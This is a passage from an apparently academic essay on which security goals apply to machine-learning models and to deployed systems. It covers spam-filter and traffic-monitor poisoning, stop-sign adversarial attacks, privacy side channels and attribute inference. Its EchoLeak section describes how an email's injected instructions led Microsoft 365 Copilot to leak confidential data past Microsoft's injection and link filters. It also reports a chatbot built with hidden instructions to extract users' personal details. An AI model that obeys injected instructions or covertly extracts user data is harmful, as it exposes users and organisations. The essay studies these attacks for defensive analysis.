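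A user's own assistant can also leak information about them. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this by having an assistant draft a reply from stored memories about its user, then showing only the reply to a second model, which tries to infer the user's attributes. A guess counts as correct only if it names the attribute behind a request, so guessing that the user wants a low-sodium meal does not count.

These studies support a separate privacy goal up to a point. It is hard to call the Reddit experiment a breach of confidentiality. Nobody broke into a system or leaked a record. The comments were public, and when Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised them, they found almost nothing beyond common links and quotations. The attribute, such as the writer's income, may never have been in any database.

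Some of the victim's data have still been collected, because the attacker always begins with something about the person, such as a comment, a scan or a recording. He uses the language model as a tool, and it works as its makers intended, so an analyst could reasonably call this misuse and leave it off a list of attacks on machine-learning systems. The privacy risks that Papernot and colleagues list all concern training data and would not cover it. A privacy goal covers it only if the goal protects everyone whom data describe.

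### When the owner and the person described disagree

Saltzer and Schroeder defined "unauthorized" by the wishes of whoever controls the information. In the hospital example, that is the hospital or the vendor, never the patient. Suppose the hospital's contract lets the vendor sell risk scores to a life insurer. The insurer is an authorized recipient, so confidentiality is intact by the owner's standards, even though the patient pays a higher premium. The vendor is free to give up the confidentiality of its own parameters because it bears the loss, but it is harder to justify letting the vendor or the hospital give up the confidentiality of the patient's information.

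US law on information security has the same gap. The Federal Privacy Council, a group of US government agencies, quotes the statutory definition of an incident in its glossary. Under this definition, an incident either jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", or violates or threatens to violate a law or a security policy. An owner who uses personal data legally and follows their own policies therefore cannot cause an incident by doing so, even if the use harms the people the data describes.

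*Position*, by Mireshghallah and Li (2025), argues that privacy is about more than memorisation. It describes five types of privacy incident involving language models and lists the victim of each separately from whoever ends up seeing the data. In several types, the victim may be a bystander who neither runs nor uses the system. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of somebody's pet cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Websites often ask for such details when a user has forgotten a password.

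Mireshghallah and Li also examined 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection of the conversations users send to a provider. Less than 8% dealt with inferring attributes, gathering scattered public facts, or leaks through agents. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of privacy that look like confidentiality, which may help explain why the two are easy to equate.

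Having two goals lets an analyst record that the sale to the insurer respected the hospital's confidentiality but breached the patient's privacy. If confidentiality depended on the patient's wishes as well as the owner's, as a defender of the shorter list could propose, that single goal would be both met and violated whenever the hospital and the patient disagreed about a disclosure. This is the best reason for having both goals, and it fits the remark by Papernot and colleagues that the distinction comes from the trust model.

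### Privacy as control over release

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished privacy from security. They defined privacy as the ability to decide about the release of information, and security as the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. Security can enforce a decision about release only after somebody has made it.

If privacy means control over what to disclose, an attacker can aim to take that control away without stealing anything. Staab and colleagues simulated such an attack with a friendly chatbot that had hidden instructions to find out its users' location, age and sex. The users were also simulated, with instructions not to reveal these facts. Across 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. A human user in that position would have typed every word voluntarily without deciding to disclose where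 they lived.

People may not make the decision very well even without a manipulative chatbot. *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a language model could infer from short pieces of text. They did only slightly better than chance.

Control over the release of data is also an issue between users and companies that break no rules, even though no attacker is involved. Mireshghallah and Li report that Anthropic had trained on consumers' conversations only with explicit permission, but in September 2025 it began to use them unless the consumer opted out, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who did not. According to Mireshghallah and Li, all the major providers had by then adopted some version of opting out. It is debatable whether such a default leaves the decision with the user.

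### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account of privacy in 2004, which she called contextual integrity. People share information in settings that have their own norms, and a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting. ("Integrity" here refers to following those norms, not to protection from tampering.) A description of a flow specifies the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

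For example, a hospital sends a patient's scan to a radiologist so that she can treat him. If the hospital sent the same scan to his employer, it would violate his privacy. It would also violate his privacy if it sent the scan to the radiologist on terms that let her sell it. Confidentiality is only one of the terms that a setting can impose.

Under this account, the list of attack goals would also include moving information out of the setting it belongs to, even when all of it is public. The agent that linked Hacker News accounts to names did this. Anybody could read the forum comments and the LinkedIn pages, but a user might still object to his manager reading them side by side. The account also applies to lawful operators, since the vendor's sale of risk scores may well break the norms of medical care even if its contract with the hospital allows it.

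A definition of privacy based on norms works only if somebody knows what the norms are. People disagree about what a chatbot company may do with a conversation, and a tester cannot measure a system against norms that nobody has settled. Differential privacy has the advantage of producing a number, but that number can be irrelevant to whether information is used acceptably. A doctor who tells a colleague everything about a patient in order to treat the patient has breached no norm. An insurer may use a differentially private statistic in a way that most patients would find outrageous.

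### The objectives in NISTIR 8062

NIST (2017) acknowledged in a bulletin that much of its guidance on trustworthy systems had concentrated on confidentiality, integrity and availability. According to the bulletin, unauthorized access to personal information falls under information security and is a critical aspect of privacy, but people understood the other privacy risks less well. The bulletin introduced NISTIR 8062, *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems*, by Brooks, Garcia and colleagues. The report adds three objectives for engineers, and Mondaq's *NIST Publishes Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management to Assist Agencies* gives their definitions. The attacks and operators' problems in the table below are illustrations from the hospital.

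| Objective | What it requires | A possible attack | A problem without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People, owners and operators can make reliable assumptions about personal information and its processing | An intruder secretly changes a setting so that the server keeps every scan | The vendor reuses old scans to train an unrelated product |
| Manageability | Operators can alter, delete or selectively disclose personal information | An intruder blocks patients' requests to correct their records | The vendor deletes a patient's file, but θ still depends on it |
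| Disassociability | The system can process information without linking it to people or devices more than its operation requires | An outsider matches unnamed scans to named patients | The vendor stores names that the model never uses |

An earlier discussion draft from NIST put more weight on motive. It defined predictability partly by the reason for collecting the information, and described predictability as helping to avoid "unpleasant surprises" for the public. Reusing old scans for an unrelated product is one such surprise.

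Only disassociability adds much to a list of attack goals, because matching unnamed records to names is a distinct aim. Lermen and colleagues measured how often an agent achieves it. The intruder who changes the storage setting is attacking integrity. The one who blocks corrections is attacking availability, because the patient is the legitimate user. European data-protection specialists likewise add three privacy goals to the classical triad.

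Predictability and manageability are more useful as demands on the operator, most clearly in the case of deletion. A hospital can remove a file from its database in seconds, but the vendor may have to retrain the model to remove that file's influence on θ. Until then, the patient has lost some control over his information, which protection against intruders cannot restore.

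## Which goals apply to the model alone, and which only to the deployed system?

In the 2018 version of their paper, Papernot and colleagues say that integrity and privacy make sense both for a model on its own and for the whole system that uses it. They call availability "ill defined for a model in isolation" but say it makes sense for the system and for the environment it operates in. For a driverless car, the environment includes the road and everybody else on it. They add that a secure model is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a secure environment.

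Confidentiality, which the passage doesn't classify, applies to both the model and the deployed system, because the vendor's parameters are part of the model and the referral letters on its server are part of the system. The table shows how each goal could fail in the hospital.

| Goal | The model alone | The deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A rival works out θ from the model's answers | An intruder copies this morning's referral letters from the vendor's server |
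| Integrity | A tiny change to a healthy patient's scan moves h(x, θ) from 0.2 to 0.8 | An intruder raises the flagging threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, so the software stops flagging many sick patients although every probability is correct |
| Availability | None: h(x, θ) has a value for every scan, whether or not anybody can compute it | A flood of slow scans delays the emergency department's results by forty minutes |
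| Privacy | The model's unusual confidence reveals that an acquaintance's scan was in the training set | The server's error messages reveal that another clinician has already submitted the acquaintance's scan |

Integrity at the level of the model has a fairly exact meaning. For a classifier that outputs a label, Papernot and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for the smallest change r that produces the label l he wants:

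r* = the smallest r for which h(x + r, θ) = l

The altered input x + r must also be a valid input, such as an image with legal pixel values. The formula contains no server, user or network, so a tester with a copy of h can look for r* on a laptop. If r* is tiny for most inputs, the model is easy to manipulate wherever the vendor installs it.

Privacy is slightly different because it depends on where the parameters θ came from as well as on what the model h does. Two vendors could in principle train identical functions, one using data from real patients and the other using invented patients, and only the model trained on real patients could expose anyone.

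### Why a function has no availability

Availability, which concerns whether users receive outputs when they need them, applies only to the deployed system. The model alone is a function that assigns a number to every scan. If h(x, θ) = 0.83 for some patient, that remains true when the vendor's server is down. Users, delivery and response times come with the computer that evaluates the function, and with the accounts and network that connect the computer to the hospital.

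The deployed system also supplies the model's inputs. Papernot and colleagues point out that models may perform badly when some features are corrupted or missing, so an attacker can subvert a system by denying it those features. If the hospital's model expects the patient's age and somebody cuts the link to the patient database, the model is unchanged, but the server no longer has a complete input x to give it.

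The label "ill defined" is less convincing for the requirement that outputs be meaningful. Papernot and colleagues remark that an attacker who can alter unlimited amounts of training data could make the algorithm learn any function, "leading to complete unavailability of the system". A tester could discover this damage from h alone, by checking its answers against known diagnoses, but could not easily explain how this attack differs from a very thorough attack on integrity. Energy and delay per input might also count as an availability property of a model, at least once someone has written the program that computes it.

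The paper calls availability ill defined for a model, but three sentences later it says that the "integrity and availability" of a driverless car's vision model are needed, though not sufficient, to keep the road available to other vehicles. The model here is presumably the vision software running in the car, which is already a small system.

### The car that stops

Papernot and colleagues illustrate availability with an attack that feeds a driverless car images that make it stop immediately. The attacker changes something in the scene, such as the surface of a traffic sign, so that the model assigns a high probability to a stop sign that is not there. The car's control software acts on this output and brakes.

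The model produced the wrong output the attacker chose, which is an integrity failure. The model is still available, since it produced that output on time. Availability is lost only when the car brakes. The owner then can't use the car, and if it blocks a highway, as in the 2016 version, drivers whose own cars work also lose the use of the road.

Papernot and colleagues say the example holds only if the system relies on the model for decisions that affect its availability. A car that only shows the recognised sign on the dashboard would display the wrong sign and keep moving. Whether an integrity failure in a model becomes an availability failure therefore depends on how the manufacturer has connected the model to the brakes, which nobody can learn by studying h.

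The same thing can happen more slowly in the hospital. If an outside clinic's altered scans produce hundreds of false positives, the radiologist's list of urgent cases fills with healthy people, and sick patients wait longer.

### Private models in leaky systems

A secure model is not sufficient for a secure system, because the system can leak information or misbehave even if the model at its centre would not. The claim is only trivially true of a road, because a parked lorry can block it even if every vision model is secure.

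Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) tested this for privacy in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They define a privacy side channel as a case in which an attacker who probes the components around a model learns significantly more about the training data or users' queries than a similarly capable attacker could learn from the model alone. They studied four types of component, all in common use or proposed as defences.

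| Component | Its purpose | What the attacker learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Removes duplicate records | Whether a given image was in the training set | Found 98.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
| Input preprocessor | Splits text into tokens, the short pieces that a language model reads | The full list of tokens, which included some Reddit usernames | Recovered the whole vocabulary of GPT-2 with about 820 million queries |
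| Output filter | Stops a language model from repeating its training text | Private cryptographic keys | Recovered about 90% of 1,000 keys, with roughly 340,000 queries on average |
| Query filter | Rejects series of similar queries, which may come from an attacker | Whether another user had submitted a given image | Classified all 2,000 test images correctly |

The duplicate filter is the most surprising entry, because developers use it partly to protect privacy. Models memorise repeated records more readily than unique ones. But if a filter deletes every copy of a repeated image, whether it keeps one record depends on whether another is present. An attacker can contribute a wrongly labelled copy of somebody's image and later check whether the model learned the wrong label. If it didn't, the filter probably deleted the copy, which means the original was in the training data too.

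Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on 250 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The new attack found 40.9% of members when the filter kept one copy of each image instead of deleting every copy. Without the filter, the best earlier attack that also planted one copy found 4.0% at the same false-positive rate.

The filter also invalidated the differential privacy guarantee, which covers two datasets that differ in one record. The team planted 256 near-copies of a single image, removed near-duplicates, and then trained models with differential privacy. After filtering, datasets that had differed in one record differed in 256. When the theoretical ε was 1, 1.5 and 3, the whole process had a measured ε of at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an ε of 1 limits an attacker to finding about 0.14% of members, whereas an ε of 7.5 allows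 about 90%.

The proof was correct, but it applied to the records that reached the training algorithm, which were not the same set the developer had collected. Debenedetti and colleagues say a correct guarantee would have to cover the filtering and the training together. One could therefore reply that the filter is part of how the model is made, and that "the model alone" was too narrow a description. This reply works reasonably well for a filter applied before training, but much less well for components added afterwards.

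The output filter is one of these. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has one that blocks text matching the training data. If a system with a perfect filter produces a passage, that passage was not in its training data. If the system does not complete a passage that any capable model would complete, the passage was probably in the data. To test how much this could reveal, the team gave a group of public language models a simulated filter and added 1,000 private keys to the filter's list. The team never trained the models on the keys, so the models could not have leaked them, but the attacker still recovered about nine in ten through the filter.

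The query filter exposes people who are not in the training data. With θ fixed, h(x, θ) depends only on x, so the model cannot reveal other users' queries. But a filter that compares each query with everyone's past queries has to store them. In the test, it rejected an image exactly when a simulated user had already submitted it. If the hospital's vendor installed such a filter to stop rivals from probing the model, a curious clinician could use it to find out whether a colleague had recently had an acquaintance's chest scanned. Keeping a separate history for each account would close the leak, but an attacker could spread queries over many accounts.

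These experiments mostly used systems that the team had built, with attackers who knew which components were in place. The exception is Copilot, whose filter is not public. The team checked which changes to a popular open-source project the filter blocked, and inferred that GitHub had last collected training code around October 2021. The date is harmless, but the attack worked against a commercial product without inside knowledge. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because the leaks from repeated data are worse than the side channel.

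### EchoLeak

A deployed system may also hold data unrelated to training. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a different product from GitHub Copilot, is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, it searches the material the employee can open, adds what it finds to the language model's input, and returns the model's answer. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations among the sources Copilot searches.

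In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could exploit this arrangement with one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, a case of prompt injection. If an employee later asked Copilot a question and its search picked up the email, text in the email could make the model include confidential material in its answer, formatted so that the employee's software would send it to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. The attack got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its restriction on which websites the software could contact.

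Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that the attack could have leaked anything in the model's context, including the entire chat history and the documents Copilot had fetched. None of this was in θ or the training set, so the usual tests for model leakage, such as membership inference, would not have detected the risk, and training with differential privacy would not have reduced it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its identifier in the public list of security flaws. According to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The copy of Microsoft's record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists the effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none. Aim Labs, however, advertised the attack as a "complete compromise of Copilot data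 integrity". The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if the model and the deployed system are considered separately. The model followed an outsider's instructions, which is a serious integrity failure, and the main result for the company using it was the exposure of its documents.

EchoLeak is an imperfect example of a secure model not being enough to make a system secure, because the model itself was not secure. It still shows that a system's confidentiality can fail completely while the model's parameters and training data remain secret. The filter that leaked keys is better evidence that a system can expose data that the model alone would not.

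Nobody is known to have stolen anything with EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral seem to go too far in calling it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in Copilot, which was reported to Microsoft in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to retrieve sensitive messages from the inbox and hide them in a link, which the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

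Aim Labs notes that a company can configure Copilot to ignore emails from outside. The language model would be just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions if it received them, but the stranger's email would no longer reach it. If a change elsewhere in the system can keep a vulnerable model from causing harm, it is less obvious that a secure system needs a secure model.

### Attacks that fool a detector but not a car

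If a secure model is necessary for a secure environment, then every environment with an insecure model is insecure. A system that stays safe even when its model makes the errors an attacker wants would be a counterexample.

Since about 2017, researchers have printed patterns that make object detectors overlook stop signs, and have usually measured success by the share of video frames in which the detector misses the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether a car would actually drive past the stop line.

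They took five combinations of a published attack and a detector, printed the altered signs at full size, and filmed each one beside a real road from 45 metres away down to 4 to measure the detector's success rate in each of nine distance ranges. They then ran a driving simulator with the rest of a driverless car's software, including a tracker, a route planner and controls for steering and braking, and randomly deleted sign detections to match the measured rates. They ran each combination ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

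The detectors missed the altered signs about 45% of the time on average, and over 70% of the time for the most effective attack. But the car never crossed the stop line in any setting where it stopped reliably for an ordinary sign.

Most of this is due to the tracker, which starts to follow an object after detecting it in several consecutive frames and drops it only after missing it in several. The team took tracker settings from other projects, and these require five, six or forty consecutive misses before the tracker drops an object. If a detector misses a sign in 60% of frames, independently each time, the chance that it misses any particular six frames in a row is about 5%, and for forty frames it is about one in 750 million. Occasional detections can therefore be enough to keep the car tracking the sign.

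Distance also matters, because the car needs about 15 metres to stop at 30 miles per hour. The detector often missed one of the altered signs at long range, but it still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which left the car enough time to brake. The average success rates also overstate the attacks' effect. The highest, 71.2%, weights all nine distance ranges equally and counts every miss as a success, even though the same detector missed ordinary signs every time in five of those ranges, all beyond 20 metres. Over the four nearer ranges, the attack's average was only about 35%.

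So far this is a fairly good counterexample, because the attacker repeatedly violated the model's integrity and the car still behaved correctly. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole car. They focused on the distances between where the detector can first see a sign and where it is too late to brake, and they matched the sizes at which a sign appears to an approaching camera. The original attacks had caused no violations by the car in the settings below.

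| Detector | Missed detections, original attack | Missed detections, redesigned attack | Runs in which the car crossed the stop line, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph (after a further adjustment), 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The original attack on YOLO v2 caused more misses than the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 but had no effect on the car. The location of the misses matters more than their number, so a model's average error rate under attack is a poor guide to the safety of the system.

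The rest of the car's design also affects whether an attack succeeds. With other tracker and brake settings, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in up to half the runs at 35 miles per hour, but in none when the car could brake harder. The redesigned attack succeeded in about 98% of runs across all these settings.

Wang and colleagues also tested a printed T-shirt that an earlier group had designed to hide its wearer from detectors. In the simulator, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original shirt and about 82% with a redesigned one. The same type of software that compensated for errors about stop signs did not compensate for these errors, even with the original shirt, which had not been adapted to attack the whole system.

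These experiments took place in a simulator, and the attackers had full knowledge of the detectors. Wang and colleagues note that the effect on real driving systems is still unclear.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the perception system of a commercial car in real driving conditions. That result came from one car, and later claims about attacks on commercial systems were each based on at most one vehicle model.

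Much of the team behind the simulator study then ran a broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs and tried them on four cars from major brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. Because manufacturers keep their models secret, the team designed the attack patterns on two public detectors and hoped the patterns would also fool the cars. On an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather, they drove each car at 5 miles per hour past altered stop signs, 25-mph signs or both, depending on which signs it could recognise.

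The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, with three runs of each. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar detectors. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, which recognised altered speed-limit signs correctly.

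Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the low rate. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. These cars seem to store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops a sign within about three seconds.

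This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign from the car but easier to make the car detect a false one. Suppose a car has five separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability 0.5. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To make the car detect a false sign, he has to succeed only once, because the car will then remember it, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Wang and colleagues calculate that the gap between these success rates can reach 93.8 percentage points or more. When they recalculated the results of some earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, success rates fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less. A memory that prevents a car from missing a real stop sign could therefore make it easier to cause the stopped car that Papernot and colleagues describe.

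It is less certain that memory explains the car park results. The only car without sign memory was never fooled, and the only car that was fooled had it. Four cars are too few to prove much, but at least some of the attacks may have failed for a simpler reason, which is that patterns designed on public detectors did not fool the manufacturers' models. If so, the rest of the car had no errors to handle. The team could see only what the car displayed, so the road test cannot distinguish a resistant model from a system that tolerates the model's errors. The simulator study can, because there the team measured the detectors' errors before adding the rest of the car.

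The road test also measured only the dashboard display, counting an attack as a success if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Whether anyone then drives through the junction depends on whether the driver, or any automatic braking, relies on the display.

### Is a secure model necessary?

The claim is false if taken literally. The simulated car stopped safely at signs that its detector missed in a large share of frames, so an attacker can violate a model's integrity without harming the system or anyone around it. If the claim were true, almost no system containing an image classifier could be secure, because researchers can find misleading inputs for nearly every classifier they examine closely.

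A weaker version of the claim still holds, that a model has to be secure against errors that the rest of the system would pass on. In the simulator, these errors were long runs of missed detections just before the braking point, and once the attackers aimed for them, the tracker no longer protected the car. This version is harder to use because a developer can't test it on the model alone. The vendor of a detector would need to know how the car tracks objects and how hard it can brake, and would have to repeat the test whenever the manufacturer changed either.

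The surrounding system can do less to protect confidentiality and privacy. A tracker can correct a missed sign because some time passes between the model's output and the car's action. Once a rival has copied θ, or a clinician has learned that his acquaintance was in the training set, no later component can take the information back. The system can still intervene before the answer leaves the server, for example by showing clinicians only "flagged" or "not flagged" instead of a probability. That may protect a model that would otherwise leak, so a secure model is not strictly necessary for these goals either. But the protection has to work the first time, and it can itself leak information, as the filter with the private keys showed.

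How well a system limits the harm from a model's errors can also change while the model stays the same. The hospital's radiologist now reads the flagged scans first and the others later, so an attacker who makes the model miss a patient's disease delays the diagnosis but probably doesn't prevent it. If the hospital starts sending unflagged patients home to save money, the same error means that nobody reads the scan.

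## When do the same attacks serve both integrity and availability goals?

Integrity and availability attacks come closest to being strict duals in a two-class classifier, such as a spam filter. Under the 2010 definitions of Barreno and colleagues, swapping the labels "spam" and "legitimate" turns an integrity attack (spam gets through) into a typical availability attack (the filter blocks legitimate mail).

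### Swapping the labels

An example with ten invented messages shows what follows from this exchange. The derivation starts from the definitions of Barreno and colleagues but does not come from their paper. Suppose a filter scores each message and blocks those that score above zero.

- Five legitimate messages score −4, −3, −2, −1 and 1.
- Five spam messages score −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

An attacker tampers with the training data so that every score moves by 2.5 points, either up or down.

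| | Legitimate messages blocked (false positives) | Spam messages let through (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1 | 1 |
| Every score moves up by 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Every score moves down by 2.5 | 0 | 3 |

Swapping the spam and legitimate labels and reversing the sign of every score gives the same ten messages again, because the legitimate ones at −4, −3, −2, −1 and 1 become spam at 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The swap also turns the upward attack into the downward attack, and its three false positives into three false negatives. So for this filter and this attack the duality is strict, meaning that every true statement about what an upward shift does to legitimate mail has a true counterpart about what a downward shift does to spam, and vice versa.

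When the scores are less tidy, swapping the labels turns a statement about one collection of mail into a statement about the same collection with its labels reversed. This still works for any two-class filter, as long as the learning algorithm treats the two labels alike and the attacker can also make every change with the labels reversed.

Some real algorithms nearly treat the labels alike. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe how SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, scores each word w:

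score(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. Exchanging S and H turns a word score of 0.8, for example, into 0.2. The filter then smooths the word scores and combines them into a message score between 0 and 1. These steps preserve the symmetry if the filter gives unfamiliar words a neutral score of 0.5. Only the default cut-offs are asymmetric. SpamBayes labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between, whereas symmetric cut-offs would be 0.15 and 0.85.

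### Whose inputs can the attacker change?

Once a filter is in use, a spammer can reword his own spam until it gets through, but he usually can't reword somebody else's legitimate email until the filter blocks it, because an outsider normally has no access to that email. This may be why the example of an availability attack from Barreno and colleagues was an inbox buried in bounced messages and angry replies, with no altered legitimate mail.

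During training, the spammer has the opposite problem, because his emails raise the spam scores of the words in them. Nelson and colleagues assume that these emails are always correctly labelled as spam. To lower the scores, he would need users to label his emails as legitimate. Huang and colleagues considered this unrealistic for a filter that serves one person or a small organisation. It is hard to trick people into marking spam as legitimate, but they might well mark a garbled legitimate message as spam. With webmail, however, many account holders may be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose.

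An outside spammer therefore finds integrity easier to attack when the filter is in use, and availability easier to attack during training.

### Two attacks on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues tested two poisoning attacks that satisfy this restriction. In the dictionary attack, the attacker adds tens of thousands of ordinary words to spam, so that SpamBayes learns to treat those words as evidence of spam.

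Rare words make a spam filter vulnerable because attack emails can change their scores sharply. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and one word appears in two of the legitimate emails and none of the spam. Its spam score, before smoothing, is 0. After training on 101 attack emails that contain the word, the score is 0.98. The same attack raises the score of a common word, one that appears in 1,000 of the spam and 2,000 of the legitimate emails, only from 0.33 to 0.35. Huang and colleagues explain that any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but that the email is quite likely to contain several rare words.

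The experiments drew a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 real messages. The more effective of two realistic versions of the attack took its 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack is much larger than 1% when measured in words, because each attack email is enormous. Together, 204 of them contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

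The focused attack aims to block one particular email. For example, a company bidding for a contract might send the client spam full of its competitors' names and products, so that the filter blocks the competitors' bids. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 and tried the attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages. When the attacker had guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the SpamBayes filter changed its classification of 12 of the 20 targets. That is 60%, but the percentage is rough because the sample is so small.

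Both attacks cause false positives, which makes them availability attacks in the 2010 scheme. Under the broader definitions of Papernot and colleagues, the focused attack is equally an integrity attack, because the attacker picks a message and decides how the filter will label it, while almost all other mail arrives as usual.

### Poisoning a traffic monitor

Huang and colleagues compare the SpamBayes attacks with an attack that they and others had designed to cause false negatives. It targeted a detector of unusual traffic on Abilene, a backbone network. The detector recorded the volume of traffic on each of the network's 54 links and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few directions in which data vary most. It treated variation in those directions as normal and raised an alarm when traffic deviated too far from them.

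The attacker planned to flood a target on the network later, so during the detector's training week he added junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route. This made traffic on that route vary more. The detector learned to treat large variations there as normal, so the later flood was less likely to raise an alarm. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When chaff increased the average traffic on the links by 10%, it missed 28%, even though this attacker could see traffic only at the point where he entered the network.

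A slower version spread the chaff over many weeks. In this test, the operator discarded any traffic that the previous week's detector had flagged, then retrained the detector on the rest. The attacker started with a little chaff and added more each week, so that much of it passed as normal and entered the next training set. When the chaff grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took much longer but was harder to notice.

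| | Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Chaff attack on the traffic monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the attacker wants | False positives | False negatives |
| What he changes | He adds a few emails with whatever content he likes | He adds some traffic to measurements he doesn't otherwise control |
| Labels in the training data | Spam or legitimate | None |
| Size of the attack | 1% of training emails | 10% more traffic on average |
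| Result | 36% of legitimate emails misclassified | Missed floods rise from 3.67% to 28% |

Both attacks are poisoning, but their methods have little else in common. Whether an attacker could switch from one goal to the other depends on the application. Nobody labels the traffic monitor's training data, so Huang and colleagues thought attacks on its availability were potentially feasible too, although their experiments covered only evasion. To switch goals, the spammer would first have to get his emails labelled as legitimate.

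### How much corruption can any learner tolerate?

One theoretical result applies equally to both goals. Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples. As Papernot and colleagues report, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε unless

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, ε = 0.1 and the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

An example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose two candidate rules agree about all mail except one recurring newsletter, which makes up 10% of genuine messages and which only one rule labels as spam. In a training set of 10,000, the attacker controls 909 examples and the other 9,091 are genuine. About 909 of the genuine examples are copies of the newsletter with the correct label, and the attacker makes all of his examples copies with the wrong label. The training set then contains about 909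 copies with each label, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing the correct rule. If it chooses the wrong one, its error rate is 10%. In general, if the newsletter makes up a fraction ε of genuine mail and the attacker controls a fraction β of the training set, the two labels are equally common when β = ε(1 − β), or β = ε/(1 + ε).

The argument is the same whichever label is correct. Swapping "spam" and "legitimate" throughout turns a false positive into a false negative but does not change the limit.

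The limit applies even to the best possible algorithm, and a real one can do much worse. With β = 1%, the lowest error rate the theorem allows an algorithm to guarantee is about 1%. With 1% of its training emails poisoned, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, or about 18% of all mail if half is legitimate.

### From one input to all of them

Much of the literature on poisoning distinguishes integrity goals from availability goals by how many inputs the model gets wrong. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes availability attacks as reducing a model's accuracy across all its inputs, and targeted attacks as making the model misclassify a specific set of inputs while leaving the rest unaffected to avoid detection. This definition does not depend on whether the errors are false positives or false negatives.

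There is no natural line between targeted integrity attacks and availability attacks. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack on a group of similar inputs, which *Fragile Giants* places between the two. In the hospital example, suppose 50 of the 1,000 test patients live in care homes, and the vendor's model originally diagnoses 47 of them correctly. If poisoning makes the model wrong about all 50, its overall accuracy falls from 94.5% to 89.8%. To the vendor, this is a targeted integrity violation, because the model works as before for everyone else. To a doctor who visits the care homes, it is an outage, because she can no longer use the model for any of her patients there.

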